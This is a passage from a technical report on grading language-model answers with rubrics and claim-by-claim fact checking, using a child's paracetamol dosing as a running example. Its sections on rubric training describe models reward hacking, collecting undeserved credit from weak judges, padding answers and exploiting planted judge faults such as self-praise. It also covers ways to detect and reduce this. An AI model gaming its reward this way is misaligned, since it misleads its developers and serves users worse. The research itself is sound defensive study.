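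*A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) found that many criticisms of rubrics relied on anecdotes or on a narrow idea of what a rubric is, and that few came with empirical evidence. Sadler's paper is mainly a conceptual argument, so it can't show how often preset criteria produce a wrong grade. He would rather teach students to make holistic judgements by having them evaluate a wide range of work. That might suit a university course, but it doesn't help a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of grades for one training run.

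His argument is stronger for automated grading than for teaching. A teacher who notices a serious fault that isn't on the list can still mark the work down or write a comment. In HealthBench, the judge receives one criterion at a time and marks only whether the answer meets it. If an answer to the parent also recommends an ice bath, and no criterion mentions ice baths, the judge has nowhere to record the danger. Such gaps become less common when each question has its own rubric and when criteria are collected from real failures, as OpenAI's physicians do, but a new model can still make a mistake that nobody has seen before.

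Separate marks also hide how parts of an answer affect each other. An answer might say "ring 111 if his nappies stay dry" and, two paragraphs later, "you don't need to call anyone tonight". A judge that looks only for the first sentence will award the points. The rubric's writers could add a criterion about contradictions, but marking it would require the kind of overall reading that the rubric was meant to replace. The same is true of a criterion about whether a frightened parent could find the urgent advice quickly.

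As an alternative to the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues have the judge read the whole rubric and choose the final score itself. The judge can then take the contradiction into account, or let an overdose outweigh everything else. This method performed slightly better than the weighted sum in their training experiments. But nobody can recalculate the score from the separate marks, so a developer who doubts the score has to rely on the judge's overall impression again.

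## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

In the paracetamol example, a detailed answer that recommended twice the permitted dose scored 0.75, and a short, safe answer scored 0.60. A scoring error like this makes one comparison wrong on a benchmark, but in training it changes how the model answers later questions from parents.

### How a rubric score becomes a training signal

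Rubric training uses the loop from the start of this report, with an LLM judge's rubric score as the reward, so it reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Suppose four answers to the parent score 0.75, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45, and the top-scoring answer is the one with the overdose. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so their training scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the overdose answer more likely and doesn't encourage the safe one.

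A rubric that gives partial credit can rank answers that would all fail a pass-or-fail check. If a model has a 10% chance of passing the check and writes eight answers, all eight fail 43% of the time, and under pass-or-fail scoring the model learns nothing from that question. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Their reward combined a rubric based on experts' explanations with a measure of what the search found. It differed between answers in 44% of groups of answers, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

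### What rubric training gained

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric training with a simpler method, in which the same LLM judge gives each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points, and come from the version in which the judge reads the rubric and then gives one overall mark, rather than from the weighted sum.

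The HealthBench figure may overstate the method's benefit. HealthBench grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored higher. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because the score there depends on choosing the right option and so the gain can't be explained this way.

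In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, prepared without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, prepared from a reference answer | 35.9% |

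Just showing the judge a reference answer produced about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, while splitting that information into criteria adds less.

### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Gunjal and colleagues tested how much of a rise in rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge that costs much more to run, and kept all other settings the same.

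Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the models' answers against the same rubrics during training, but their grades were never used as rewards. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of these judges on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

The **exploitation rate** is the share of newly earned credit that the reference judges reject:

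exploitation rate = Σ *wNJ* / Σ *wN*

The sums run over every criterion for every test question, and *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three reference judges mark the criterion as not met, and 0 if any of them accepts it. If the training judge starts to credit criteria worth 50 points, and the reference judges unanimously reject criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

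With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters), the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

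The formula counts only new credit, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that two thirds of the model's total reward was undeserved. The rate can also rise because genuine improvement slows down, which leaves mistakes as a larger share of the new credit. But the answers did stop improving. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reward according to the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end.

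HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, followed a similar pattern. The model trained under GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. Training under the weak judge therefore still improved the model's score overall. The model trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

The reference judges are also models and can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers. The reference judges' macro-F1 was between 79.4 and 81.3, and that of GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, was just over 80 in both subjects. By this measure, it was as good as the judges checking it, so some of the 15% to 21% may be credit that the model deserved. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. It gave more undeserved credit than GPT-OSS-120B,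 and the difference looks far larger than a gap of four to six points would suggest.

### Three ways the judges gave too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and all three reference judges refused it. The cases fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

| Checker error | Share | Example |
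|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the time between doses, but the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to ring 111 about dehydration, but the answer only describes dehydration as serious |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for signs that call for an ambulance, but the answer only tells the parent to watch for worrying symptoms |

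GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. Some of the errors may therefore come from how people and models write criteria. The first error is more likely when a criterion contains two requirements, and splitting the criterion in two would prevent it. The physicians who adapted HealthBench to Japan split criteria this way, but nobody has tested whether their version is harder to exploit in training.

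### Judges with and without the rubric

To look for surrogate errors in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with those of the original model on 500 prompts. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

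| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete and lengthened them from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, but all three judges independently rated the trained model lower overall.

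However, these judges' instructions favoured short answers. They had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score. They also had to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter one that was fully accurate. This wording probably explains some of the preference for the original model.

The drop in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the scale counts mistakes regardless of an answer's length. An answer with one or two errors gets about 5, and one with five or more gets 1. A longer answer can therefore score lower even if the share of its claims that are false is no higher. As the trained model's answers met more of the criteria that reward including something, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed no clear change. For a worried parent, three false statements are still worse than one, however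 many true ones surround them. The comparison used only LLM judges, though doctors would be better placed to say which model's answers serve patients.

The disagreement was much milder on HealthBench's questions. The average overall rating from judges without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points, and a majority of them preferred the original model in 57% of untied comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's rubrics, which contain more penalties. But these judges never saw those rubrics and the model wasn't trained on them, so the penalties can't explain why the judges rated the trained model less harshly here. A simpler explanation is that its answers to these questions had lengthened less, to about 3,400 characters.

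A better judge also reduced this problem but didn't solve it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused the remaining decline by rewarding answers for adding material. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

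During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind, by weight, to 42.5%. On the second kind, it fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without any information about the patient.

The imbalance is understandable because an expert can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer could go wrong. Under such a rubric, an extra paragraph may earn points and will rarely lose any. In the paracetamol rubric, a paragraph on why children get fevers earns 2 points, and no criterion deducts points if it pushes the advice about ringing 111 to the bottom of the page.

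This explanation fits the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by training a model on rubrics with more penalties. They also ran each setting only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences between runs.

### Planting a known fault in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which faults a judge has, so it is hard to tell when a model began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known fault. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detects a chosen feature. The feature was a particular word, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers could then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

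They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model probably produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

The model took between 68 and 478 training steps to begin exploiting the feature. Wang and colleagues found that the time depended on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Blessings were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, and the model began to exploit them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took 460 steps to exploit it on medical questions and 478 on instructions. When a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces the two together, so the model depends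 less on chance to discover that the feature alone raises the reward. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible and suggests that models will first exploit habits that look like quality, such as a tidy structure or a cautious tone.

The self-praise bonus did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted fault, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. A fault in the judge can therefore leave a model worse than it was before training.

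These planted faults are simpler than those in real judges, which have many faults at once. The "clean" rubric score also came from an LLM judge.

### Remedies for checker error

GPT-OSS-120B's results show that using a stronger judge works as a remedy, but the price matters because a judge has to grade hundreds of thousands of answers. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

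Ordinary code can check some rubric criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't fill it in when the answer is wrong or missing it. For criteria that code can't check, the language model acts as an ordinary LLM judge.

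On ordinary answers, this grader was no more accurate than one without the code (95.0% compared with 95.3%), but it did better on faulty answers. It gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of cases designed to fool it, compared with 21.2% without the code, and in 11.5% of cases where the answer never stated a final choice, compared with 15.1%. These improvements are modest, and a normal accuracy test would not have shown them.

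*Rubric dropout* keeps the same judge but makes its mistakes a less reliable source of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the answers to a question in that step were scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward on some steps and nothing on others. On average this doesn't change which answers training favours, but it adds noise, especially to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

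GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Late in training, Claude's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% when dropout removed half the criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the averages were 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it.

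The best scores during training were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout. It mainly slows the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without. Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the question. Both judges used the same rubrics, so the experiment doesn't test whether dropout helps with anything the rubrics leave out.

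### Remedies for faults in the rubric

Developers can also test a rubric for loopholes before they train on it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives it full marks. A second model confirms that the defect matters, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

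On pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The bad answers seem to be essential, because accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing an answer that had them.

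The researchers then trained three small models on the rubrics. RubricArmor's rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. They also led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, so their advantage doesn't come only from longer or more elaborately formatted answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. Calling it indirect is fair, because they didn't track whether reward and answer quality diverged during training. The system depends on a model to recognise defects, so the rubric will leave out any medical error that this model fails to recognise.

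Yu and colleagues give no reward to an answer that fails a criterion labelled essential. If the dose were labelled essential, training would stop favouring the paracetamol answer with the overdose. Their models beat ones trained only on final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but that result reflects the whole system, including the code checks.

Two other proposals address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Developers could add penalties for known bad habits, such as padding or self-praise. Or they could update rubrics during training, by comparing pairs of the model's recent answers and writing new criteria for whatever has started to go wrong. Updating could catch faults that nobody predicted, which a fixed list of penalties would miss. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing both proposals, and Wang and colleagues mention both as ways to reduce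 reward hacking, but neither group has measured how well they work. Penalties may achieve little, as the criteria about mistakes did in Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics.

### Knowing when to stop

If a model's answers improve at first and get worse later in training, the developer can keep the checkpoint with the best answers. The developer can't find that checkpoint from the training reward, which keeps rising even as the answers get worse. A panel of expensive judges can identify it, but not every developer can afford one.

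Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training records for signs of hacking. It is given the questions, answers, scores and rubrics, but isn't told which fault the researchers planted. It estimated the step at which hacking began in all six runs by comparing early answers with late ones, and its errors totalled 120 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

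Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the **self-internalization gap**. The model first writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric and without it. For each answer,

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

where each average is over the pieces of text in the answer. If the model gives each piece a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, the gap is about −0.22. As the model learns to write such answers unprompted, the gap should shrink towards zero. If it learns tricks that only fool the judge, the gap should stop shrinking.

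This works because the model's answers already score much higher on a rubric when it can see that rubric. According to the reference judges, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. Training under GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Developers can't show the model a rubric in real use because a new question doesn't come with one.

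In all four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' scores, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. In the medical runs under GPT-4o-mini, stopping when the gap was smallest gave a reference reward at most 0.13% lower than stopping at the ideal moment. Using GPT-4o-mini's own score to decide when to stop gave a reward 0.45% to 1.81% lower.

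But the gap can reveal only checker error. It measures how close the model's answers are to those it writes when shown the rubric, so if the rubric rewards padding, the gap shrinks as the padding grows. In the medical run under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking up to the final checkpoint, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to that checkpoint's.

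## What does checking a text claim by claim find, and what does it miss?

A rubric can miss mistakes that its writers didn't think to list, such as the advice about an ice bath. Claim-by-claim checking can catch false statements that nobody predicted, because it looks for evidence on each claim the answer makes.

### From a text to a score

Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of the seven-month-old boy, "Infant paracetamol contains 120 mg in 5 ml. He can have it up to four times a day." A typical system checks this in five steps.

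1. **Split the text.** A language model divides the text into atomic claims, which each carry one piece of information.
2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** Nobody can check "He can have it up to four times a day" without knowing who "he" is and what "it" is. The model rewrites the claim as "A seven-month-old boy can have infant paracetamol up to four times a day." Researchers call this step decontextualization.
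3. **Find evidence.** The program searches Wikipedia, the web or another chosen source for relevant passages.
4. **Give a verdict.** A model reads the claim and the passages, and decides whether they support it.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** The usual score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, called factual precision. A stricter rule accepts a text only if the evidence supports every claim.

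*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces claim-by-claim checking to FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023). FActScore came with 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which researchers still use to test new methods. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biographies contain an average of about 31 claims each, of which human annotators found about 20 supported.

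Several methods have changed parts of FActScore, though none has replaced it. SAFE splits the text into claims, then works out what each pronoun refers to, and adds a measure of how much the text covers. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and keeps details such as dates and places with them. RefChecker writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. VeriFact compares the text with a list of facts it should contain.

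A verdict on a claim can be only as reliable as the evidence used to check it. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to vets' questions against quotations supplied in the answers. Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its quotations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fabricated almost none. Even a genuine quotation may come from a source that is wrong, and VetScore doesn't detect this because it measures only whether the quotation supports the claim.

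### One text, several scores

A text has no natural number of claims, so its precision depends on how the model splits it. Suppose the chatbot's reply is: "Paracetamol eases pain and fever. You can buy infant liquid without a prescription, and it contains 120 mg in 5 ml. He can have it up to four times a day, at least four hours apart, with or without food. The right dose for him is 10 ml." The last sentence gives twice the permitted dose. If the model treats each sentence as one claim, three out of four are true and the precision is 75%. If it splits the first three sentences into seven smaller claims, seven out of eight are true and the precision is 88%. Adding four trivial truths, such as "a thermometer measures temperature", to the original four claims also raises the precision to 88%, but the parent still reads the same wrong dose.

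A text can score much higher when it is checked claim by claim than sentence by sentence, because one false detail makes a whole sentence false. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash against Wikipedia. The grader accepted 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences.

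Splitters also differ widely in how many claims they produce. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) ran several splitters on the same six test settings and measured how well the final verdicts matched the correct ones.

| Splitter | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's method | 22.9 | 65.5% |
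| VeriScore's method | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp, which decides when to split | 1.7 | 65.9% |

The two extremes did worst. These systems differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But very fine splitting could hurt because, in four of the six settings, a text passed only if every claim passed. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject 34% of entirely true texts with 8 claims and 69% of those with 23.

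### Mistakes in the splitting

The splitter can also change what the text says. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) points out that it can turn a false claim into a true one. If the reply wrongly recommends 10 ml and the splitter writes "5 ml", the correct dose, the checker will approve a claim that the reply never made. Some autoformalizers made the same kind of silent correction when they translated altered proofs into Lean.

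A splitter may also leave a claim out, repeat one in different words, or drop a condition such as "for children over three months". Each repeat of a true claim raises the precision.

More context may prevent some of these mistakes. VetScore gives its splitter both the passage to be split and the part of the answer before it, so the splitter can identify what words such as "it" refer to. Kartáč and colleagues also cite a study of medical texts in which FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims, while VeriScore often left claims out.

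A claim can also be accurate but too small to check well. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that turns each claim into a question, asks a model the question several times, and treats consistent answers as a sign that the claim is true. One claim was "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A model asked about her profession could correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, and the inconsistency would count against a true claim. The original sentence listed all five of her professions, so a question based on it would have worked better.

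### When splitting improves the verdict

Splitting a claim into smaller ones helps most when each comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on several datasets. On one, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when the checker received separate evidence for each part, but barely changed it when the checker received the whole claim's evidence for every part. On another, where the smaller claims were noisy and had no evidence of their own, splitting lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07.

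The benefit of checking claim by claim also depends on the model doing it. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether a source supported a text, using either a plain request or instructions to split the text, find evidence for each part and then combine the results. The instructions raised the accuracy of the four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The four ordinary models also improved on fact verification and question answering, but they all did worse on summaries, by 0.4 to 7.2 points. Eliav and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are better at following structured instructions.

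*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier studies that also found no consistent gain across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths.

Scoring claims is clearly better than scoring sentences for locating errors. Bouchard and colleagues had five models answer the same prompts repeatedly, and scored each claim or sentence by how well the other answers agreed with it. They measured how often a false item received a lower score than a true one, where guessing would give 50%. The best methods reached 67% to 80% for claims and 57% to 72% for sentences. Part of the difference arises because sentences are harder to score, since one false detail in a long sentence is easy to miss. The method measures only agreement, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

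### Small claims and lost context

Smaller claims make it easier to say exactly what is wrong, but they can lose the context that makes them true. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One claim RefChecker extracts from this is that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that includes the overseas departments would seem to contradict it. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so the entire claim fails even if only the year is wrong.

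TriQua stores the population as a core claim with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. It searches for evidence using all three together but scores them separately. If only the year is wrong, the sentence earns two points out of three.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human annotations of the ChatGPT biographies. TriQua had the smallest average error with all five models they tried, but the margins were usually narrow. With the main model, its scores were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. Its correlation with the human scores was about the same as RefChecker's. The human scores came from counting atomic facts, which favours a method that counts small units over one that keeps sentences whole.

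Partial credit is also sometimes inappropriate. The claim "Aspirin is suitable for children over 6" is partly right, because aspirin is suitable for some people, but it gets the age wrong, because the NHS rules aspirin out for under-16s. The correct part doesn't help a parent who acts on the claim.

### True claims arranged to mislead

Checking claims one by one can miss meaning that comes from how they fit together. "He had a vaccination on Monday. His fever began on Tuesday" suggests that the vaccination caused the fever, which might lead a parent to ignore an infection, even if both sentences are true. An answer can also mislead through emphasis, by opening with three paragraphs on how harmless most fevers are and leaving the warning about a stiff neck to the last line. If the answer omits the warning altogether, there is no claim to check.

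A splitter can preserve a connection that the text states explicitly. Magomere and colleagues' model has a separate step that identifies words expressing cause, time or comparison, so it would keep "the vaccination caused his fever" as a claim. If the text only implies the connection, this step has nothing to extract.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from texts that arrange true events in a misleading order. In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with another man. The misleading version reports only events that happened, but it puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts to Amy.

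One study used GPT-4o-mini to break each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into a list of events, then shuffled each list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, presenting each event as happening after the last. Two annotators examined 200 of the new summaries and found that nearly all of them changed the meaning but kept the individual events intact.

Zheng and colleagues gave each checking method the original book or script and measured how often it scored a truthful summary above a misleading one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

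| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% |

All the models in this test are old, and a current model would probably do better at judging the whole summary. A better model would help FActScore much less, because splitting the summary into claims discards the order of events before any claim is checked.

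DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions, checks each claim as usual, and then compares the order of the events in the summary with their order in the source. Its formula is

score = *α* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *α*) × *D*

where *α* is the share of claims that describe events, *E* and *D* are the shares of true events and true descriptions, and *O* is the share of event pairs in the right order. Take a summary with one description and three events, all true, that moves the last event to the front. Two of the three pairs are now in the wrong order, so *O* is 1/3 and the score is 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.5. FActScore would give the same summary full marks.

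This elaborate procedure scored only one point higher than asking the same model to judge the whole summary. It also checks only the order of events, so it could miss the problem when an answer buries its most urgent sentence, since that answer may contain no events.

### When the evidence disagrees

FactReasoner also models relationships, but between claims and evidence rather than between claims. Most methods assume that the passages they find don't contradict each other. FactReasoner estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and in its fullest version also compares the passages with one another. It then calculates the probability that each claim is true.

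In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, a claim starts with a probability of 50%. One passage supports it with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which lowers the claim's probability to 32%. A third passage then contradicts the second. This weakens the evidence against the claim and raises the claim's probability to 59%, although the third passage isn't directly about the claim.

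Marinescu and colleagues report that their method performs better than FActScore and VeriScore. It could at least show the conflict between the official paracetamol guides that give different doses for the same child. It would not detect a misleading arrangement of claims, because it does not link claims to each other.

### Adding coverage and risk to the score

Precision alone favours short answers, since "Paracetamol is a medicine" scores 100%. SAFE's remedy is to set a target number of true claims, *K*. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1, and a measure called F1@*K* combines it with precision:

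F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

VetScore instead weights each claim by the harm it could cause if it were wrong. A model rates this harm from 1 to 5, and the program raises the rating to the power of 2.426. Kartáč and colleagues chose this exponent so that, in a text with one claim at each level, the most dangerous claim carries half the total weight. A claim rated 5 therefore counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1.

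The table below applies these measures to the paracetamol reply, split into four claims. The assumed harm ratings are 1 for what paracetamol does, 4 for the strength of the liquid, 4 for how often to give it, 5 for the dose and 1 for each trivial claim. *K* is 8.

| Reply | Precision | F1@8 | Weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paracetamol is a medicine" | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| The original reply, with the double dose | 75% | 50% | 54% |
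| The original reply plus four trivial truths | 88% | 88% | 56% |
| The reply with the correct dose but no warning signs | 100% | 67% | 100% |

F1@8 gives the one-line answer a low score, but it rewards padding even more than precision does because it counts true claims whether or not they are useful. It also ranks the padded reply with the double dose above the reply with the correct dose. Weighting claims by risk removes almost all the benefit of padding, but it gives full marks to the one-line answer and to the reply that leaves out every warning sign, because it scores only the claims a reply makes.

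VeriFact's list of expected facts could catch the missing warnings, but somebody has to decide what belongs on that list, much as a rubric's writers decide what a good answer contains. Liu and colleagues left coverage out of TriQua's score because choosing a target number or a list of facts adds another subjective judgement.

### Checking the links in a proof

Every statement in an argument can be true even though one doesn't follow from another. Suppose a proof says that a number is divisible by 6, therefore divisible by 4, and therefore even. The conclusion follows from the starting point, but the first step is wrong, because 18 is divisible by 6 but not by 4. A theorem prover would miss this error if it checked only whether numbers divisible by 6 are even.

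*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the first such mistake in a proof written in ordinary language. A language model breaks the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and what remains to be shown at each point. Another pass flags suspicious steps. The system then writes down exactly what each flagged step needs to establish, such as "if a number is divisible by 6, it is divisible by 4", and translates it into Lean.

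The result in Lean is strong evidence only if the translation is faithful, so a model scores how well the formal statement preserves the assumptions, the conclusion and the overall meaning. If the score is too low, the system revises the statement and tries again. Simple numerical claims go to an ordinary algebra program.

Wang and colleagues tested this on proofs in which experts had confirmed the first error, if there was one. FaithSieve, running on GPT-5.4, gave exactly the right answer for 81.4% of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. FaithSieve examines each proof in many stages, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from Lean.

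The method suits mathematics because each step has to follow with certainty, which is rarely true of medical advice. Dry nappies are evidence that a baby is dehydrated, but they don't prove it, so a checker would have to judge how strong the evidence is, which Lean can't do.

### Claims as a training reward

Magomere and colleagues used claim-level checks to train the model that splits a text into claims. They started with a small model trained on a larger model's examples, then trained it further with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The reward depended on whether the output was correctly formatted, whether the checker reached the same verdict as people when given the model's claims, and whether an LLM judge found faults in each claim, such as missing context or invented details. Together, the two stages of training raised the macro-F1 of the final verdicts by 2.6 points over the untrained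 model given the same instructions.

Huang's reward for splitters combines completeness, faithfulness to the original text and a measure of how little the claims overlap. One measure isn't enough, because a splitter that returned the whole text as a single claim would do well on the first two but get zero for the third, while one that produced unrelated claims would do well only on the third.

Training a model to write answers with such a reward raises a different problem, because the model can choose what to claim. If all the other claims in an answer are true, adding a useful but uncertain statement cannot increase a precision reward, and reduces it if the statement is false. Precision also depends on the share of claims that are false, not their number, so it would not have penalised the rubric-trained medical model for making more false claims in longer answers.

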